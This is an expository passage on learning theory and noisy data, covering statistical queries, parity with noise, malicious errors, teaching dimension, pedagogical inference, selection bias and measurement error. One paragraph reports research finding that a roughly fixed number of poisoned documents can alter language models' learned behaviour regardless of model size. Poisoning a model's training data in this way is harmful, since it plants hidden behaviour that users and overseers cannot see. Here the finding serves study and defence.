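Testing conditions separately works because it relies on proportions in large groups, which random flips distort predictably. In *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning from Statistical Queries*, Kearns turned this into a general method. The learner queries the probability that a random labelled example has some property, such as "spotted and diseased", and never sees individual examples. Each answer is correct to within a tolerance the learner chooses, which must be large enough to achieve with a reasonable number of examples.

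Noise is easy to undo in such answers. Write the label y as +1 for diseased and −1 for healthy. The noisy label is y with probability 1 − η and −y with probability η, so on average it is

(1 − η)y − ηy = (1 − 2η)y.

The same factor, 1 − 2η, applies to the average of the label multiplied by anything computed from the features. Suppose 80% of spotted plants are diseased, so their average label is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. At η = 0.2, 68% will be labeled "diseased" and the average falls to 0.36. Dividing by 1 − 2η, which is 0.6, restores the original value. Averages that involve only the features need no correction, and Kearns shows how to split any question into a part that depends on the label and a part that doesn't.

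Dividing by 1 − 2η also magnifies the sampling error, so the learner needs about 1/(1 − 2η)² times as many examples. Angluin and Laird's bound contains the same factor. If the learner doesn't know η, it can try a series of closely spaced guesses. It measures the averages only once, since they don't depend on the guess, then computes a rule for each guess and keeps the rule that agrees best with a large noisy sample.

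To use the recipe, a designer has to rewrite a learning method so that it needs only averages. Kearns does this, for example, with a method that David Haussler devised in 1988 for rules that require a few out of many features. Haussler's method drops a feature if even one positive example lacks it, so a single wrong label can remove an essential feature. Kearns's version drops a feature only if the share of positive examples that lack it exceeds a small threshold. In both versions, the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the total number of features. However, it grows with the cube of the number of relevant features in Kearns's version, compared with in direct proportion to that number in Haussler's.

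ID3 partly fits the same description, since entropy depends only on each label's share of a group. But near the bottom of the tree, a group may contain only two or three plants, which is too few to estimate a share within any useful tolerance.

Kearns found that practically every class of rules then known to have a fast PAC learner also had one that used only statistical queries. These classes were therefore learnable at any noise rate below one half. The noise rate may also vary over time. If the assistant types carefully for a week and then makes a burst of errors, the learner can shuffle the examples so that the errors look much like ordinary random noise. This works as long as the average rate stays below one half and the timing of the bursts is unrelated to which plants the assistant is recording.

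### A rule that averages cannot find

A lamp is connected to 100 switches and is on when an odd number of the switches in a hidden set are on. A learner has to find the hidden set from examples of switch settings, each labelled with the lamp's state. This kind of rule, called a parity, is easy to learn when the labels are correct. Each example gives a linear equation modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0, and slightly more than 100 random examples are usually enough to find the hidden set by Gaussian elimination.

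However, a learner can find out almost nothing about a parity from averages. Even if the learner knows the positions of all the relevant switches but one, the lamp is on half the time. Any two different hidden sets give the same answer for exactly half of all settings. Kearns proves that for any statistical query about n switches, the correct answer varies across the 2ⁿ possible hidden sets with a variance of at most 1/2ⁿ⁺². For 100 switches, this is a standard deviation of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶. If the learner asks for answers to within 0.001, it can receive the same reply for all but about 2 in 10²⁵ hidden sets. A million queries would still leave nearly all the sets possible. The proof doesn't rely on any unproven assumption about which computations are hard.

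Noisy examples contain enough information to find the hidden set. With random settings, every wrong parity differs from the right one half the time. At η = 0.2, a wrong parity therefore disagrees with 50% of the noisy labels on average and the right one with 20%, a gap of 0.3. With this gap and N = 2¹⁰⁰, the argument behind Angluin and Laird's bound shows that about 1,600 examples suffice for 95% confidence. But a learner that tried every rule to find the best one would have to check 2¹⁰⁰ sets.

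Elimination fails with noisy labels because it adds examples together, and their errors accumulate. The sum of t labels is right with probability

1/2 + (1/2)(1 − 2η)ᵗ.

At η = 0.1, the sum of two labels is correct 82% of the time, the sum of ten 55% and the sum of fifty 50.0007%. *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model* (2000) presents a way to find the answer with much shorter sums. Kothari, Lin and Manohar (2026) describe the method in *Strongly Refuting Semirandom Linear Systems in Subexponential Time*. The learner divides the n switches into about ½ log₂ n blocks and groups the examples that have identical settings in the last block. In each group it picks one example and adds it to all the others, which cancels that block. It then repeats this for the next block. Each round doubles the number of original examples in a sum, so each final sum contains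 at most about √n of them, or ten for 100 switches. When only one switch remains, the sum of the labels is slightly more likely than not to show whether that switch belongs to the hidden set, and the learner decides by a majority vote over many separate sums.

However, the learner needs a huge number of examples to find enough coincidences. The number of examples and the running time both grow as 2 to the power of a multiple of n/log n, and trying every set would take time that grows only slightly faster. But if the hidden set lies within a known group of about log n · log log n switches, the running time becomes polynomial in n. This gave the first class of rules that a learner can find quickly despite random noise but provably cannot find quickly from statistical queries.

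A 2005 variation needs only slightly more than n examples but takes even longer. Kothari and colleagues reported in September 2026 that nobody had improved on these two algorithms in over twenty years. Their own work concerns the problem CN2 had with randomised data. Given random labels, their algorithm produces a proof that no parity rule fits much more than half of them, and it takes about as long as the older algorithms take to find a hidden set.

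Some secret-key and public-key encryption schemes rely on the difficulty of this problem, according to *Towards Worst-case Hardness for Low-Noise LPN* (Aggarwal, Gupta and colleagues, 2026). The paper proves that the problem remains hard on typical inputs even if the noise rate shrinks as the number of switches, n, grows, for example as 1/√n, provided that two related problems about error-correcting codes are hard in the worst case. With 10,000 switches, a rate of 1/√n means one wrong label in a hundred. In the statistical query model, such data would count as almost clean, so the noise rate alone is a poor guide to how hard learning will be.

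### Errors that an adversary chooses

Valiant considered a much harsher kind of error in 1985. With probability η, an adversary replaces an example's features and label with any others it chooses. The adversary knows the target rule, the distribution of examples and everything the learner has computed so far. In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, Kearns and Li defend this as a model of rare but unpredictable faults, such as failing hardware that garbles whatever it sends. A guarantee that holds against the worst adversary also holds for accidental errors that occur at the same rate.

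Kearns and Li proved that no learner can reach accuracy ε unless the rate of malicious errors, η, is below ε/(1 + ε), no matter how many examples or how much computing time it has. Their proof uses separate sources of positive and negative examples, but a single source and two kinds of plant are enough to show the idea.

Suppose 90% of plants are of a common kind that is healthy under both rule A and rule B. The other 10% are of a rare kind that is diseased under rule A and healthy under rule B. For ε = 0.1 the learner must be wrong about less than 10% of plants, so it has to classify the rare kind correctly. The adversary always inserts a rare plant with the wrong label, which is "healthy" if rule A is true and "diseased" if rule B is true. Out of 1,100 examples, the adversary supplies 100, and the 1,000 genuine ones consist of about 900 common plants and 100 rare ones. Under either rule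 the learner sees about 900 healthy common plants, 100 rare plants labelled "diseased" and 100 labelled "healthy". It can't tell which hundred rare plants are genuine, and more examples won't help because the proportions stay the same.

In general, the genuine rare plants make up a share (1 − η)ε of the data and the inserted ones a share η. The two are equal when

(1 − η)ε = η, or η = ε/(1 + ε).

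For ε = 0.1 this is 1/11, about 9%. An adversary with a higher rate can produce the same balance by supplying genuine examples some of the time. Kearns and Li informally interpret this to mean that 90% accuracy requires an error rate below about 10% in the training data. They also show that a learner with enough examples and time can tolerate a rate below ε/4 by choosing a rule that disagrees with nearly the fewest examples. For a wide range of rules, then, the tolerable rate of arbitrary errors is proportional to ε.

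The contrast with random flips comes from where the errors fall. At η = 0.2, random noise mislabels about a fifth of the rare plants, so most of their labels are still right. The adversary corrupts a number of examples equal to only a tenth of the genuine sample, but all of them concern the rare kind, so half of the labels for that kind are wrong.

Learners that see only positive examples tolerate even less error. Suppose there are t kinds of plant, and each of t candidate rules excludes exactly one of them. Under the true rule, the genuine positive examples can include all the other kinds equally often. If the adversary inserts the excluded kind just as often, the learner cannot tell which kind is excluded. By the same argument, learners of rules that require certain values of n yes-or-no features can tolerate only an error rate below ε/(n − 1), which is about half a percent for 20 features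 and ε = 0.1. Kearns and Li point out that the same limit holds if the errors are ordinary label flips. Learners that also see negative examples can tolerate any rate of such flips below one half, because they can see how often the excluded kind is labelled negative.

### Four types of noise

Arbitrary replacements differ from random flips in that an adversary chooses the errors and may change the features as well as the label. Sloan separated these two differences by adding two intermediate types of error.

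| Type | What happens | Tolerable rate η |
|---|---|---|
| Random misclassification | Each label flips with probability η | Below 1/2 |
| Malicious misclassification | With probability η, an adversary may choose the label | Below 1/2 |
| Random attribute noise | Each yes-or-no feature flips with probability η, and the label stays correct | Below ε, if the learner minimises disagreements |
| Malicious error | With probability η, an adversary replaces the whole example | Below ε/(1 + ε) |

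Malicious misclassification does no more harm than random flips because chance still decides which labels the adversary may change, and the adversary can only choose whether to flip those labels or leave them correct. Each label left correct gives the target rule one fewer disagreement with the data and any other rule at most one fewer, so the target rule keeps its lead. The error rate can therefore differ from plant to plant, as long as it never exceeds η.

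Sloan's thesis extends this result to an adversary who sees the whole training set before choosing which labels to change, up to a share η. The example of the two kinds of plant refutes that extension, because the adversary can make rule A and rule B indistinguishable again by changing the labels of half the rare plants, about 5% of all labels. The original guarantee holds only if the adversary cannot choose which examples are open to error.

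Even random noise in the features is harmful. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 plants have spots and are diseased, the other 900 have neither spots nor disease, and the assistant wrongly records whether a plant has spots 15% of the time. About 135 healthy plants will be recorded as spotted, compared with 85 diseased ones. Most plants recorded as spotted are then healthy, so the rule with the fewest disagreements with the data calls every plant healthy, including all the diseased ones. This happens whenever 900η exceeds 100(1 − η), or η exceeds 0.1. Sloan shows that in general the limit on η for minimizing disagreements is ε.

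Sloan contrasts this with Quinlan's experiments, in which noise in the labels did more harm than noise in any one feature. Sloan suggests that the PAC definition is stricter because it covers the worst possible distribution of examples. Quinlan also measured error differently, testing trees on noisy records, whereas Sloan counts mistakes about plants whose features are correctly recorded. On the assistant's noisy records, "always healthy" is the better answer for a plant marked as spotted.

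Other strategies can do better than minimising disagreements. *The Difficulty of Random Attribute Noise* (Goldman and Sloan, 1991) gives an algorithm for learning rules that require several features at once. It tolerates any noise rate below one half, without knowing the rate, provided that every feature flips equally often. The paper also shows that when each feature has its own rate, random noise is nearly as harmful as malicious errors, and no algorithm can tolerate more than a little of it. Rates usually differ in practice, since a moisture meter and a ruler seldom fail equally often. Sloan had also claimed a fast algorithm for handling feature errors chosen by an adversary, but withdrew the claim in *Corrigendum to Types of Noise in Data for Concept Learning* (Sloan, 1992) and left open whether such an algorithm exists.

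### Corrupted shares and fixed numbers

Later work on robust estimation makes stronger assumptions about the genuine data and obtains more useful guarantees against arbitrary errors. The median is the simplest example. In 1,000 readings from an unbiased scale with a random spread of 10 g, a single reading of a million grams shifts the mean by about a kilogram. Even if 5% of the readings are absurdly large, the median moves by only about 0.7 g, because it depends on the order of the readings and hardly at all on how extreme they are. Taking more readings does not remove this shift if the corrupted share stays the same, just as repeating a measurement does not remove its bias.

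The problem is harder with many features, because if the learner takes the median of each feature separately, small errors in hundreds of features add up. Since 2016 computer scientists have had fast methods that largely avoid this. To pull the mean far in some direction, bad examples must either lie far out in that direction or be numerous, and both increase the spread along it. The methods look for directions in which the spread is larger than genuine data would produce, remove or downweight the examples responsible, and repeat. The remaining error depends mainly on the share of corrupted examples and barely on the number of features. But the learner needs to know roughly how widely genuine data spread, and like pruning, these methods may discard rare genuine cases.

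These results all describe corruption as a share of the data, which suggests that a larger training set can tolerate more bad examples. Souly and colleagues found in 2025 that this can fail for language models when the bad examples are poisoned documents, which someone has planted to change what a model learns. A roughly constant number of poisoned documents was enough to affect models of different sizes, although the larger models trained on much more text. If that number stays the same while the training set grows tenfold, the share needed falls to a tenth of what it was, so a safety limit set as a percentage would become too lenient.

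The experiments covered particular changes in behaviour, in models smaller than the leading ones of the time, and the pattern may not hold for every kind of corruption. The pattern is compatible with Kearns and Li's limit, which concerns accuracy over all examples. A learner can be wrong about every example of a kind that makes up half a percent of the data and still satisfy the PAC guarantee for ε = 0.01. Only genuine examples of the same kind counteract bad examples of a rare kind, so adding text about other things does not reduce their effect.

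## Teachers who choose the wrong examples

Valiant's adversary misleads a learner by inserting false examples, but a teacher can also mislead one with true examples that are unrepresentative, badly ordered or suited to a different learner. Checking the labels won't reveal this, because every label is correct. The harm depends on how much the learner relies on the teacher's choices, and one well-known early program relied on them almost completely.

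### Winston's arches

Around 1970 Patrick Winston, at MIT, wrote a program that learned to recognise structures made of toy blocks. It turned each scene into a network of objects and relations, such as "supports" and "touches", and compared the network with its current description of the structure. Minsky and Papert (1971), in *Progress Report on Artificial Intelligence*, describe how it learned what an arch is from four scenes.

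| Scene | Label | Change to the description |
|---|---|---|
| Two upright blocks with a brick across the top | arch | The program stores the whole description |
| The same, but the uprights touch | not an arch | The uprights must not touch |
| The same, but the uprights don't support the brick | not an arch | The uprights must support the top block |
| A wedge on top instead of the brick | arch | The top block may be any prism |

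The two negative scenes are "near misses" because each differs from an arch in only one important respect. In a lecture published by MIT OpenCourseWare, Winston stresses that the program learns something definite from each one, without thousands of trials. If the uprights in a single scene had touched and also failed to support the brick, the program could not have determined which fault mattered.

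The lesson therefore had to suit the program. Minsky and Papert warn that presenting examples in a bad order could mislead the program so badly that it had to back up or start again. What it learned also depended on the classes it already had. Given a stack of three blocks and a stack of four, both labeled as columns, it generalized that a column could have any integer number of blocks, because "integer" was its only class that contained both numbers. A program that already had a class for small integers could have generalized more narrowly from the same correct labels.

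Rule learners of the 1980s would have learned little from Winston's lessons, because their pruning and significance tests discard conditions that only one example supports. In the arch lesson, only one scene supports each condition.

### The fewest examples that single out a rule

*On the Complexity of Teaching* (Goldman and Kearns, 1992) measures how short a lesson can be. For each rule in a class, it takes the smallest set of correctly labelled examples that excludes every other rule in the class. The teaching dimension is the size of the largest of these sets. The lesson has to work for every learner that chooses a rule consistent with the examples, so the teacher and learner can't agree on a code in which, say, example 17 stands for rule 17.

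Suppose the yellowness meter gives whole-number scores from 0 to 100, and a plant is diseased if its score reaches a cutoff between 1 and 100. If the cutoff is 63, the teacher can show a healthy plant that scores 62 and a diseased one that scores 63. No other cutoff fits both, and the same method works for any cutoff, so the teaching dimension is 2.

Random examples narrow the choice much more slowly. If all scores are equally common, 20 random plants leave, on average, about ten of the 100 cutoffs possible. A learner needs about 370 random plants to have a 95% chance of seeing both a plant that scores 62 and one that scores 63.

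The teaching dimension also shows why near misses are useful. For rules that require certain values of some yes-or-no features, *Mixed Initiative Active Learning* gives the teaching dimension as the smaller of r + 2 and n + 1, where n is the number of features and r is the number that matter. If three of 20 features matter, five examples are enough. The teacher shows two positive examples that differ in every irrelevant feature, then three near misses, which are negative examples that each violate a single condition. For random examples without noise, the earlier bound is about 250 examples to reach 90% accuracy with 95% confidence.

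Some simple rules take many examples to teach. Suppose a greenhouse holds 1,000 plants and at most one is diseased. A teacher can show which plant is diseased with one example, but to teach that all are healthy, the teacher has to show all 1,000, because any plant left out might be the diseased one. The teaching dimension of a class of rules is the number of examples needed to teach the hardest rule in it. Goldman and Kearns prove that removing a single rule from such a class, here "all are healthy", reduces the teaching dimension from 1,000 to 1.

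A short lesson can also mislead a learner that uses the examples in another way. The plants scoring 62 and 63 determine the cutoff, but a learner that uses them to estimate how common the disease is will get 50%, whatever the true figure.

*Exploring Machine Teaching with Children* (Dwivedi, Gandhi and colleagues, 2021) summarises studies of adults with no training in machine learning. These adults tended to pick clear, typical examples and only sometimes added borderline ones. They sometimes gave some classes far more examples than others, and some thought that consistent teaching meant showing the same example repeatedly. Dwivedi and colleagues had 14 children train an image classifier that, like most learners, treats its examples as independent random draws.

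### Treating the choice as evidence

A learner that treats the examples as random draws is a literal learner. A pedagogical learner also draws conclusions from the fact that a teacher chose these examples and not others. Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, describe both with Bayes' rule. After seeing data d, the learner's belief in a rule h is

P_learner(h | d) = P(d | h) P(h) / Σ P(d | h′) P(h′),

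where P(h) is the belief before seeing the data, P(d | h) is the probability of these data if h is correct, and the sum covers all candidate rules h′. A literal learner calculates P(d | h) as if chance had picked the examples. A pedagogical learner replaces it with the probability that a helpful teacher would pick them,

P_teacher(d | h) ∝ P_learner(h | d)^α.

This teacher prefers examples that make the learner believe the correct rule. At α = 0, the teacher picks at random among the examples that fit the rule, and as α grows, it comes closer to always picking the best one. Each formula depends on the other, so the calculation starts from random choice and alternates between them until the probabilities stop changing. Shafto and colleagues set α to 1 because a teacher who shows only the best examples can fail if the learner reasons differently than expected.

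Suppose the teacher shows one diseased plant, which scores 63. If the cutoff is t, then 101 − t scores count as diseased, and a randomly chosen diseased score is 63 with probability 1/(101 − t). This probability is 1/100 for a cutoff of 1 and 1/38 for a cutoff of 63, and cutoffs above 63 are impossible. A literal learner therefore gives more probability to higher cutoffs, up to 63, and the median of its beliefs is 40. A pedagogical learner that assumes a very large α expects the teacher to show the mildest diseased plant, since that makes the true cutoff most probable, so it sets the cutoff at 63.

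The table gives the average number of the 101 scores that each learner misclassifies after one such example, if all 100 cutoffs are equally likely.

| Diseased plant the teacher shows | Literal learner | Pedagogical learner |
|---|---|---|
| The mildest | 16 | 0 |
| One at random | 17 | 25 |
| The most severe | 43 | 50 |

A learner that trusts the teacher's choice of examples makes no errors if the teacher chose well, but if the teacher chose carelessly, it makes about eight more errors than a learner that doesn't. Showing the most severe case badly misleads both learners.

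Shafto and colleagues tested whether people teach and learn in this way. The 18 students who acted as teachers had to convey the position of a rectangle by marking points inside or outside it. When regions of equal area were compared, the teachers had put 87% of their inside points in the corners and 97% of their outside points close to the edge. Random choice would have spread the points evenly. Students who believed a teacher had chosen the points drew rectangles with the inside points near the corners, but students who had picked the points themselves did not.

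The same holds for harder material. *Pedagogical learning* (2017) reports that people who taught text-matching patterns by example gave their examples in clusters of related items. Random sampling would not produce these clusters, and a learner can exploit them.

### Robots that trust people too much

A robot watches someone walk to a goal to learn whether it may cross the grass. If grass is allowed, a person who only wants to get there takes the pavement half the time, but a person who wants to teach the robot always crosses the grass. If the robot starts out undecided and sees the person take the pavement, a literal robot, which assumes the person only wants to get there, gives a probability of two thirds that grass is forbidden. A pedagogical robot, which assumes the person is teaching, is certain of it.

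Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked which mistake is worse, taking a teacher for someone who is merely acting or the reverse. Let H₀ be a literal human, who simply acts, and H₁ a pedagogic one, who teaches. R₀ is the robot that responds best to H₀, R₁ the robot that responds best to H₁, and U the payoff that human and robot share. Then

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁).

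The left inequality holds because R₁ is the best response to H₁, and the right one because R₀ is the best response to H₀. The middle one holds if teaching helps the literal robot at least as much as acting without teaching does. In that case, the literal robot with a teacher never does worse than the pedagogical robot with someone who isn't teaching. The top two rows of the table above follow this order, with 0, 16, 17 and 25 errors.

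Which robot to build depends on both the ranking and how many people teach well. In the cutoff example, a robot that trusts its teacher does better on average if more than about a third of teachers show the mildest plant and the others choose at random.

Milli and Dragan then used data from an earlier experiment in which 60 people moved across a grid to a goal worth ten points. The grid had squares of three colours, and each colour was either safe or took away two points per step, so there were eight possible sets of rules. One group earned only their own points. The other group knew that another person would learn the rules from their path, and that they would also earn that person's points. The literal robot inferred the rules from these paths more accurately than the pedagogical one did for both groups, although the difference was not statistically significant for the people who were trying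 to teach.

One reason was that people who try to teach don't all do it as the pedagogic model predicts. That model described only 70% of them better than the literal model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated such a mixture, the pedagogical robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. At 90% the pedagogical robot would still have been ahead, so people must have departed from the model in other ways too.

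A model that mixed the two kinds of behaviour predicted people's paths far better, but the robot's inferences did not improve. Milli and Dragan give a small example in which a model that predicts behaviour less well leads to better inferences. Suppose three people have goal A and six have goal B, while the robot considers the goals equally likely. Two of the A group and four of the B group act in ways that reveal their goal, and the other three all do the same ambiguous thing. In a model with the exact frequencies, a third of each group acts ambiguously, so the robot can only guess at random for these three. A model that wrongly puts the share at two thirds for group B predicts behaviour less well, but it leads the robot to guess B, which is right for two of the three.

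### Teachers who misjudge the learner

Teachers can also be wrong about learners. *Understanding the Power and Limitations of Teaching with Imperfect Knowledge* (Devidze, Mansouri and colleagues, 2020) studies teaching programs that select examples using only approximate information about the learner. The learner gives every candidate rule a weight and reduces that weight by a fixed proportion, the learning rate, whenever an example contradicts the rule. The teaching program looks for the fewest examples that will bring the learner's expected error below a target.

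Errors about the initial weights do limited harm. If the teacher's estimates are all within 20% of the true weights, the learner's final error is at most 1.2/0.8, or 1.5, times the target. The harm from errors about the learning rate has no such limit. Suppose the teacher wants to reduce a wrong rule to a thousandth of its weight and believes that each example removes 90%. It stops after three examples. If each example actually removes only half, the rule still has an eighth of its weight, and the teacher should have given ten examples. A teacher that makes the opposite mistake gives ten examples when three would be enough.

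Devidze and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with 160 pictures of moths and butterflies and 67 candidate rules. Teaching still worked when the estimates of the initial weights were off by as much as 80%. But overestimating the learning rate could leave the learner with a high error, and underestimating it could make the lesson very long. Teachers with labels for only half the pictures also did well, but this depended on the pictures being fairly evenly spread. In an invented dataset with a few extreme points, two examples were enough to teach the rule, but a teacher whose collection lacked those two needed six.

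A teacher's model of human learners can omit a habit that nobody thought of. In *Teaching Recombinable Motifs Through Simple Examples*, Ham, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 151 people to teach three short bead patterns by making one necklace of ten beads in two colours. Suppose the patterns are 000, 11 and 001, where 0 and 1 stand for the colours. The necklace 0001100011 contains all three but also fits 46 wrong sets of patterns, whereas 0000000111 fits only 13. A program using Shafto and colleagues' formulas ranks the second necklace higher, and human teachers also tended to make simple necklaces.

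In a second experiment, 295 people tried to work out the patterns. They did better with the program's necklaces than with random ones that contained the patterns, but best with those made by people. Ham and colleagues suggest that human teachers expect learners to read a necklace from left to right, which the program's model of the learner left out. Adding this tendency made the model fit the teachers' choices better. That may not make the program a better teacher, as the example of the robot with the improved model of people shows.

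### Tests, questions and second thoughts

A teacher that is unsure of the learning rate can test the learner during the lesson and stop once it is accurate enough. Devidze and colleagues recommend this because most failures in their simulations seemed to come from stopping at the wrong time rather than from choosing poor examples.

Tests can also show which examples are missing. Meek (2016), in *A Characterization of Prediction Errors*, calls a mistake on a new example a boundary error if it disappears once the learner trains on that example with its correct label. Suppose the true cutoff is 63, but the teacher has shown only a healthy plant scoring 20 and a diseased one scoring 90. The learner puts the cutoff halfway between, at 55, and so misclassifies a healthy plant scoring 60. Adding this plant moves the cutoff to 75, which corrects the mistake and shows the teacher that the lesson lacked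 examples in this region. The new cutoff is still wrong for a diseased plant scoring 70, so the teacher should add more examples between 60 and 90.

If the learner can ask questions, the teacher doesn't need a model of the learner. In *A Computational Teaching Theory for Bayesian Learners* (Zhu, 2012), the error for a cutoff rule shrinks roughly as 1/n with n random examples, but as 1/2ⁿ if the learner chooses which examples the teacher labels. A learner can find any of the 100 cutoffs in seven questions by asking about the middle of the remaining range each time. This requires correct answers, since one wrong answer rules out the true cutoff for good unless the learner asks again.

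A pedagogical learner can ask a question to check whether it should trust the teacher. After seeing the diseased plant that scores 63, it asks about a plant that scores 62. If that plant is healthy, the cutoff is 63 and the learner needs no more questions. If it is diseased, the teacher did not choose the mildest case, and the learner can find the cutoff among the remaining 62 possibilities with at most six more questions.

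A learner that can't ask questions should at least be able to take back a conclusion, as Winston's program sometimes had to. This is easier if it stores the examples separately from what it inferred from the teacher's choice of them. If a diseased plant scoring 40 later turns up, the learner can give up the cutoff of 63 and its assumption about the teacher but keep both labels, which still show that the cutoff is no higher than 40.

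## Biased samples, faulty measurements and proxy labels

The pathologist who showed only severe cases chose a biased sample on purpose. Biased samples also arise without a teacher, whenever data collection picks up some examples more often than others. The data may also come from a faulty instrument or carry proxy labels, which record something only related to what people want to predict. Correcting any of these faults requires information from outside the training set.

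### Wages that nobody records

Suppose an analyst wants to know how much education raises the wages women could earn. Only women with jobs have a recorded wage, and they are not a random sample. A woman who could earn more than her education suggests has more reason to take a job, so recorded wages are higher on average than what all women could earn, especially in groups where few women work.

The economist James Heckman described this with two equations. The first gives the wage a woman could earn as βx + u, where x is her education and u covers everything else. In the second, she works if γz + v is above zero, where z holds the recorded features that affect this decision and v covers the rest. If u and v are jointly normal with covariance c, and v has a standard deviation of 1, the average wage of the women who work is

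βx + cλ, where λ = φ(γz)/Φ(γz).

Here Φ(γz) is the share of such women who work, and φ(γz) is the height of the normal curve at the same point. λ rises as this share falls. An ordinary regression of wages on education leaves out the term cλ, which is why *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error* (Heckman, 1979) treats selection bias as a mistake in specifying the equation. With c = $2 an hour, three groups might look like this.

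| Group | Average wage they could earn | Share working | λ | Average recorded wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less education, no small children | $10 | 30% | 1.16 | $12.32 |
| More education, no small children | $15 | 80% | 0.35 | $15.70 |
| More education, small children | $15 | 50% | 0.80 | $16.60 |

From the first two rows, education seems to raise wages by $3.38 an hour instead of $5. To correct this, the analyst needs records of women without jobs too. The analyst estimates the share of women who work in each group, calculates λ, and adds it to the regression as another feature. The two groups with more education differ by $0.90 in recorded wages and by 0.45 in λ, so c must be 2. Subtracting 2λ from the recorded wages recovers $10 and $15.

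This works only if small children affect whether a woman works but not what she could earn. If employers pay mothers less, the recorded wage in the third row will be lower and the analyst will underestimate c. Without the third row, the analyst would have two averages and three unknowns. This is why the selection equation should include at least one variable that is absent from the outcome equation, according to the manual for *heckman*, a command in the statistics package Stata.

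### Two groups in the wrong proportions

A simpler correction is enough if selection depends only on recorded features. The learner multiplies the cost of each error by the weight

w(x) = p_target(x)/p_train(x),

where p_target(x) is how common examples with features x are where the learner will be used, and p_train(x) is how common they are in the training set.

Suppose 80% of a grower's yellow plants are in the field and 20% are in the greenhouse. The assistant works in the greenhouse and samples 800 yellow plants there, but only 200 in the field.

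| Place | Weight | Diseased | Healthy | Diseased, weighted | Healthy, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field | 0.8/0.2 = 4 | 50 | 150 | 200 | 600 |
| Greenhouse | 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 | 720 | 80 | 180 | 20 |
| Total | | 770 | 230 | 380 | 620 |

Without the weights, a learner that must give one answer for all yellow plants will choose "diseased" and be correct for 38% of the crop's yellow plants. With the weights, it will choose "healthy" and be correct for 62%. *Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory* (Cortes, Mohri and colleagues, 2008) gives the general proof. Since p_train(x) · w(x) = p_target(x), the weighted average error on the biased sample has the same expected value as the ordinary average error on the target population.

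If the learner can use the place in its rule, it will call yellow plants diseased in the greenhouse and healthy in the field, and be right 78% of the time with or without the weights. Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, proved more generally that, for large samples, the ratio above is the best weight when the model cannot represent the true relationship, but equal weights are best when it can.

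Equal weights are better in that case because unequal ones waste data. For estimating an average, a weighted sample is worth about (Σw)²/Σw² equally weighted examples, which is 308 for the 1,000 plants in the table. If only ten of the 1,000 came from the field, each would have a weight of 80 and the sample would be worth about 16. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) cites a 2014 warning that the errors from weighting can become too large when selection bias is strong. Repeating the rare examples has much the same effect as weighting them. Olga Russakovsky, a computer scientist at Princeton, told Communications of the ACM that such repetition is not very effective, and preferred to add synthetic examples that change the distribution.

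### Missing groups and selection by label

The grower can calculate the weights without knowing which plants are diseased. Cortes and colleagues estimate each group's chance of selection by dividing the number of its members in the training set by the number in a larger unlabelled collection. This method has two requirements, and the biased sample alone can't show whether the data meet them.

First, every kind of example must have some chance of selection. If the assistant never visits the field, p_train is zero there and the weight is undefined. A fifth of the crop's yellow plants are in the greenhouse, and 90% of those are diseased. Anywhere from none to all of the yellow plants in the field could be diseased, so the share for the whole crop could be anywhere from 18% to 98%.

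Some recent methods report such ranges instead of a single answer. Salimi's tutorial *Learning from Imperfect Data* collects examples from 2020 to 2024. One method treats a prediction as certain only if every possible way of filling in the missing values gives the same prediction. Its designers also used it to decide which records to clean by hand. On five datasets with systematically missing values, cleaning 36% of the incomplete records was enough, on average, to match the accuracy of fully clean data. The best automatic cleaning method closed only 14% of the accuracy gap.

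The second requirement is that selection must not depend on the label once the features are known. Suppose field workers send in 90% of the diseased yellow plants but only 30% of the healthy ones, because sick plants worry them. If 250 of 1,000 yellow field plants are diseased and 750 are healthy, the sample will contain 225 of each, and the diseased share will rise from 25% to 50%. Weights based on place can't correct this because every field plant gets the same weight. The right weights are 1/0.9 for diseased plants and 1/0.3 for healthy ones, but a count of unlabelled plants gives only the overall selection rate of 45%.

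Income surveys have the same problem if people with high incomes are less likely to report them, an example given in *Sample Selection Bias*. Heckman's model can handle some cases of this kind, but it requires assumptions about the unrecorded causes. The grower can address the problem more directly by testing a random sample of the plants that the workers did not send in.

### Instruments with a constant offset

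A constant error in a feature can be harmless. Suppose plants are diseased from a yellowness of 63 upwards, but the meter reads 5 points too high. The learner will set its cutoff at 68, and every decision will be right as long as the grower keeps using this meter. The bias b makes an average weight wrong, but here it shifts the readings and the cutoff equally.

Once the grower buys an accurate meter, the learner starts misclassifying diseased plants with a yellowness of 63 to 67 as healthy, because they fall below the learned cutoff. The grower can correct the cutoff without knowing which meter is right, by measuring a few dozen plants with both meters and subtracting the average difference.

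Measuring different classes with different instruments causes a worse problem, because the instrument then predicts the label. Communications of the ACM describes medical images of tuberculosis that often came from less-developed countries with older imaging machines. Learners associated the digital signature of these machines with the disease. Such a learner may do well on more images from the same sources but fail in a hospital that uses the same machine for all patients. Adding images of healthy patients from the older machines to the training data would break the association.

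### Random errors that flatten a slope

Random errors in a feature do not cancel in the way that random errors in a label do. Suppose growth rises by β millimetres for each point of soil moisture x, so that growth is y = α + βx + e. The meter shows w = x + u, where u is a random error unrelated to x and e. A regression of growth on the readings estimates the slope as the covariance of w and y divided by the variance of w. The error u adds nothing to the covariance, which stays at βσx², but it increases the variance to σx² + σu². With enough data, the estimated slope therefore approaches

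β · σx²/(σx² + σu²).

The fraction is the reliability of the meter. If true moisture has a standard deviation of 10 points and the error has one of 5, the reliability is 100/125 = 0.8. A true slope of 2 is then estimated as about 1.6, and adding a million plants only brings the estimate closer to 1.6. This happens because many of the plants with the highest readings have positive errors. Their soil is drier than the meter shows, so they grow less than they would if the readings were correct. The textbook chapter *Endogeneity* describes the same problem in online advertising, where cookies record imperfectly who saw an advertisement and so make its effect look smaller.

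A slope of 1.6 is best for predicting growth from future readings of the same meter, which fits Quinlan's advice not to clean features that will be noisy in use. But a grower who wants to know how much growth another point of actual moisture will bring needs the slope of 2.

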